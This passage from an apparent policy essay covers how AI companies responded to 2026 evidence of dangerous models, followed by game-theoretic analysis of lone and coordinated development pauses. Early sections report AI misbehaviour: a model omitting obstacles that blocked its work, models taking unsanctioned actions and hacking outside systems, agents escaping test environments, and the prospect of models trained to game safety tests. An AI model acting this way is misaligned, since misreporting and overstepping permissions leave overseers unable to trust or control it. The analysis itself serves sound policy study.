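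The decision was also easier than it might look. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so the safe choice was mostly in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI had other reasons to look responsible. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

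OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months. According to its announcement, the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had avoided releasing the worst version of the problem but hadn't entirely solved it.

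### What rivals and governments did

The evidence had much less effect on OpenAI's competitors, at least at first. OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

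Anthropic also had reason for concern. In cyber tests, AISI had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's Sol took two. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company accidentally left the model connected to the internet.

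The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of them and allow independent investigations of the worst. OpenAI's decision to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in was a good start, but it was voluntary.

The break-in helped change the debate. In September, leaders of several companies called for the industry to slow down, and Amodei cited the incident as one of his reasons. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. By then more than four months had passed, and Anthropic had also found serious misbehaviour by its own models, so OpenAI's experience doesn't fully explain the pause.

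The US government had already intervened in June, before the break-in. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns. This was a request about one model, and in August the administration was still working out its rules for reviewing models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*.

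*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress responded to the summer's incidents by stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which would make it harder for OpenAI to relax them when they become inconvenient.

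### Delays, safeguards and stops

Clear evidence did lead companies to hold back, but seldom for long.

| What the company held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Indefinitely | Fable 5.1, a newer model with safeguards, was public by 1 September |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Two weeks | Training resumed on a smaller scale, with stricter isolation and monitoring |
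| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August, about six weeks after the break-in | The run restarted under new security requirements |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 27 days after the first public warning | OpenAI released it with extra monitoring and limited cyber access |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI resumed after addressing the security gap |
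| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI can reasonably say that this is how an if-then commitment should work. It promised safeguards for critically dangerous models and delayed Astra until it thought the safeguards were good enough. The delays were expensive, and the safeguards are much stronger than they were in July. If they work, a longer pause might have achieved little.

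Thresholds only partly explain these responses. Astra's rating triggered requirements in OpenAI's framework, but the company abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any cyber threshold. The July pause followed an actual break-in. Companies may respond to clear danger even without a threshold, though a written rule makes it easier for outsiders to see when a company fails to respond.

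The evidence never led to a lasting halt in development. Two companies withheld particular models while continuing to build stronger ones, and OpenAI's pauses in training lasted weeks. In each case the company itself decided when to continue.

Proof that a model is dangerous also doesn't settle whether a developer may release it, because the developer can reply that its safeguards are good enough. That claim is often as hard to prove as the safety of the model itself. OpenAI could show that Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software, but it has no equally convincing way to show that nobody will get past Astra's safeguards, or that its monitors will notice if Astra misbehaves.

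## Why developers who want a slowdown do not slow down alone

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) quotes this statement in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and also describes a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no lab paused. A company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reasons not to stop by itself, so the fact that no lab paused doesn't show that the companies are insincere about slowing down.

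### A game with two developers

In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one continues, it gains 4 by pulling ahead, and the other loses 3. If both continue, neither pulls ahead. But if either continues, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses 100, so each also expects to lose 100*p*.

| | B pauses | B continues |
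|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −3 − 100*p*; B: 4 − 100*p* |
| **A continues** | A: 4 − 100*p*; B: −3 − 100*p* | A: −100*p*; B: −100*p* |

Suppose both think *p* is 2 percent. If B pauses, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −2 by continuing and −5 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get −2 each, though both would have preferred the joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers are in this position whenever *p* is below 4 percent, because the gain from pulling ahead is then larger than the expected cost of a catastrophe.

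Now suppose both developers think *p* is 10 percent. A developer that breaks a joint pause gets −6 instead of 0, so neither wants to break it. But if A expects B to continue, A should continue too, because it gets −10 by continuing and −13 by pausing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, so a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate goes after a hare instead.

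Above 4 percent, then, a joint pause holds if the developers trust each other enough. If A thinks B will pause with probability *t*, pausing is worth −(1 − *t*)(3 + 100*p*) to A, and continuing is worth 4*t* − 100*p*. Pausing is better when

*t* > 3 / (100*p* − 1).

A joint pause requires less trust when the danger is greater. If *p* is 5 percent, A has to be more than 75 percent sure that B will pause. If *p* is 7 percent, 50 percent is enough, and if it is 10 percent, 33 percent.

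The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will pause. If a company is 80 percent sure that each of four rivals will pause, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 41 percent sure that all four will. If the payoffs stayed the same, 41 percent would be enough for the company to pause at a risk of 10 percent but not at 7 percent.

### What unclear evidence does to an agreement

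Uncertainty about *p* doesn't have to ruin a joint pause. If both developers think *p* is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent, they should act as if it were 10 percent, and the pause can hold.

An agreement to pause can fail when developers interpret the evidence differently. Suppose A estimates the risk at 10 percent and B at 3 percent. B will continue whatever A does. If A knows this, A will continue too, since pausing alone would only lower its payoff by another 3. Both would still prefer a joint pause to both continuing. Clear evidence that the risk was 10 percent would have let them keep the agreement, but when the evidence is unclear, one lower estimate is enough to break it.

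Two developers who agree about the risk may still both continue. Suppose both think the risk is 5 percent, but each suspects there is a 30 percent chance that the other's estimate is below 4 percent. Each is then only 70 percent confident that the other's estimate is at least 4 percent. Both need 75 percent confidence to slow down, so both continue. A test result that everyone accepts would solve this problem because each developer would know what the other believed.

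Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, anticipated the problem while all three were at OpenAI. They point out that a company that underestimates the risk sees less cost in letting its partners down. More cautious companies then expect it to do so, and also expect more harm if it gets ahead. They list five things that make cooperation likelier, each of which corresponds to a part of the game:

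- more trust that the others will cooperate (*t*)
- a better result from joint restraint (the 0)
- a smaller loss from restraint that others don't return (the 3)
- a smaller gain from taking advantage of others' restraint (the 4)
- a worse result if nobody holds back (100*p*).

Askell and colleagues also explain why drug companies, which have plenty to gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. In the game, this would reduce the payoff of 4. They add that companies usually deal with one another repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect retaliation later. This makes cooperation easier, unless progress is so fast that one advance could settle the contest.

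People disagree about which game the real situation resembles, especially when the players are countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of a race wrongly treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, because they overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes other writers who see a "trust dilemma", essentially a stag hunt, because a race makes great-power conflict and loss of control over AI more likely. In the example, these are arguments that the 4 is too high or that *p* is above 4 percent, so they can't settle the question for anyone who thinks the evidence of danger is weak.

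### When a lone pause pays

A lone pause might reduce the risk, because fewer companies would be developing frontier models and the remaining one would feel less pressure to hurry. The example has so far assumed that it doesn't.

If B continues, pausing lowers A's payoff by 3, as much as a rise of 3 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would. So A should pause alone only if pausing cuts *p* by more than 3 percentage points. If pausing lowers the risk from 10 percent to 8, A gets −11 by pausing and −10 by continuing, so it should continue. If pausing lowers the risk to 6 percent, A gets −9 and should pause. A company that thinks the risk is below 3 percent cannot justify a lone pause in this way, even if its pause would remove the risk completely.

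A large reduction in risk from one developer's pause also has a drawback, because each developer would prefer that the other pause. Suppose the risk is 6 percent if both continue but 2.5 percent if only one does. A would rather pause than continue alongside B, because it gets −5.5 instead of −6. But B then gets 1.5 by continuing alone, so it has no reason to join the pause.

Pausing alone could also raise the risk if the company that stops is more careful than those that continue. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Felstead observes that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though they can't all be right.

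*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a lone slowdown in a more detailed model. In the model, three labs race to build a very advanced AI while using half their computing power for capabilities research, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. If one lab cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a rule makes all three labs cut their research as much as the first lab did, the risk falls to 6 percent. The lone lab therefore achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that the rule does.

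An 18-point cut in risk would easily justify pausing alone in the two-developer example. But the labs in Gan's model are competing for a prize worth half the industry's final value, and no lab gains by slowing down while the others keep their pace. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the exact results mean little. The difference between the effect of one lab slowing down alone and the effect of a common rule is more informative, and it remains large when the lone lab slows down less drastically.

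A leader that pauses alone can also lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a pause and estimates that the follower would overtake the leader after about 12 months. This figure depends largely on the model's assumptions about how far behind the follower starts and how fast it catches up, so a company with a smaller lead would have less time.

### What older and newer racing models add

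*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also feel enmity, a dislike of losing to one another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

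The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and less enmity makes it safer. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the 33 and 42 percent figures to 19 and 23 percent. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care. Teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' can't tell whether taking such risks would help.

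This is knowledge of who is ahead, not of how dangerous the technology is. Every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it takes by being less careful. Test results often provide both kinds of knowledge. A company that publishes an AI model's scores may help its rivals agree on the danger while also showing them how close the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about secrecy because their firms can watch and respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on where the hazard from racing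 lies:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

Much as in the two-developer game, developers face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a stag hunt when it is moderate, and a developer gains by slowing down alone when the risk is high enough. Even when a lone slowdown is a mistake, the loss can be small. In one moderate-risk example, a leader whose rival will never slow down gets only about 1.5 percent less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing throughout.

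Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain in the middle range. If a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In June, Anthropic made the same point about a real pause, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Better verification would help, but it can't stop a company that thinks the risk is low.

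### Experiments with an uncertain disaster

Economists have tested part of this theory on people. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten, played a game about preventing a climate disaster. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players first proposed a target and made nonbinding pledges, then contributed.

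In some groups the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere within a certain range, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
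| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory predicted it would. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who contributes it, more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by only 5 points and is worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The incentive changes at a width of 15.8 chips. Below that width, the game is like a stag hunt. Above it, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, although even with the widest range the ten players as a group would gain from contributing enough to be safe.

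In 2012 the same two economists had found that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, though uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. If this carries over to AI, companies can disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still cooperate, but they need to agree roughly on which models could cause one. Similar experiments suggest that cooperation suffers most when players don't know the odds, and AI companies are closer to that situation.

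The comparison with AI companies is loose, however. A student who contributes nothing only saves a few euros, while a developer that continues can take the market from those that slow down. A generous group can also make up for one member who keeps everything, but one developer that continues may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In these respects the companies have a harder problem. But there are only a few of them, they deal with one another for years, and governments can intervene, all of which should make cooperation easier. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about where the danger begins weakens the incentive to cooperate, but poor evidence of how much uncertainty it would take for AI companies to give up on cooperating.

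Uncertain warnings may still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

### A joint pause triggered by tests

An agreed test could give AI companies the clear threshold that the luckier groups had. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model proves sufficiently dangerous, its developer stops training it. Other developers are told of the result and stop work on similar models. The problem is then investigated and protections are put in place. The companies resume once the models meet a safety threshold.

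During the pause, developers would stop training, hold back similar models from release, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this: public pressure alone, a contract between the companies, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. They consider the single auditor especially promising for the near term and think a law should eventually follow. The auditor might also make the scheme easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement between the companies.

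In the two-developer game, a failed test under the scheme would raise everyone's estimate of *p* at the same moment, which would turn many prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. The scheme would also give each company good reason to expect the others to stop, which would supply much of the trust that a stag hunt requires.

But the scheme depends on a model clearly failing. Alaga and Schuett call defining failure one of the most important and most difficult parts of their proposal, and they leave the definition open. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. Unclear tests make it impossible to do both well. In Astra's case, a high threshold would probably not have stopped any developer until OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, two days before the release.

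The companies could instead agree that a model fails whenever its developer can't rule out a dangerous ability. Under that rule, most frontier development would have stopped in the summer of 2025, when three companies couldn't rule out dangerous abilities related to biological weapons, even though that danger is still unproven. Restarting would also have been hard. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model might have to pass more demanding tests before work resumes, and a test that can't rule out danger when a pause begins is unlikely to do so later.

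Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the scheme. A developer might train a model to do well on the safety tests without making it safer, or the leader might trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. If several auditors use different tests, a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. Such manipulation is easier when the test results are open to interpretation.

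### The case for pausing first

A company that pauses publicly can lead a rival to stop too, but only if the rival thinks the risk is high enough. In the two-developer game, B can see that A has stopped before making its own choice. If B thinks the risk is 10 percent, it faces a stag hunt and will stop, because it gets 0 by stopping and −6 by continuing. If B thinks the risk is 3 percent, it faces a prisoner's dilemma and will continue, because it gains 1 by doing so.

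A doesn't have to be sure that B will follow. If both would otherwise continue at a risk of 10 percent, a lone pause is worth trying when the chance that B follows is above 23 percent. If A can resume after a few weeks and loses only 0.5 instead of 3, a chance of about 5 percent is enough. The case for a lone pause therefore seems strongest for a short, public one, which can be worth trying even if B probably won't follow.

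A pause may also be a credible warning, as GovAI argued about Anthropic's old policy. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview a "very strong signal" that changed the political landscape, and asks what a three-month pause in development might do. *We're not ready* suggests, with very low confidence, that a national ban could help even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously one government took the threat.

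If a pause leads to regulation, it can change the payoffs as well as people's beliefs. A law that halved the gain from pulling ahead, from 4 to 2, would also halve the risk at which a joint pause becomes stable, from 4 percent to 2 percent. The companies could then keep an agreement on weaker evidence. Going first also has some experimental support. In games like Barrett and Dannenberg's, groups coped better with an uncertain threshold when members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

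The main weakness of this argument is that rivals can interpret a pause in several ways. They may take it as evidence that frontier AI is dangerous, that the company that paused has poor security, or that the company wants good publicity before selling shares. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic could say that its own safeguards were good enough. Repeated pauses over dangers that never appeared might also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

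A rival that keeps going for a while may still be willing to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a joint slowdown, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and then both slow down. A leader that expects its rivals to stop when it does may therefore give up on a joint slowdown too soon, although it would have to accept losing its lead.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training is a small test of these ideas. The delay is public, and Anthropic has asked for laws that would bind its competitors. The delay may be enough to persuade a rival that already thinks the risk is high to slow down too. To persuade one that thinks the risk is low, Anthropic would probably have to share more of its evidence.
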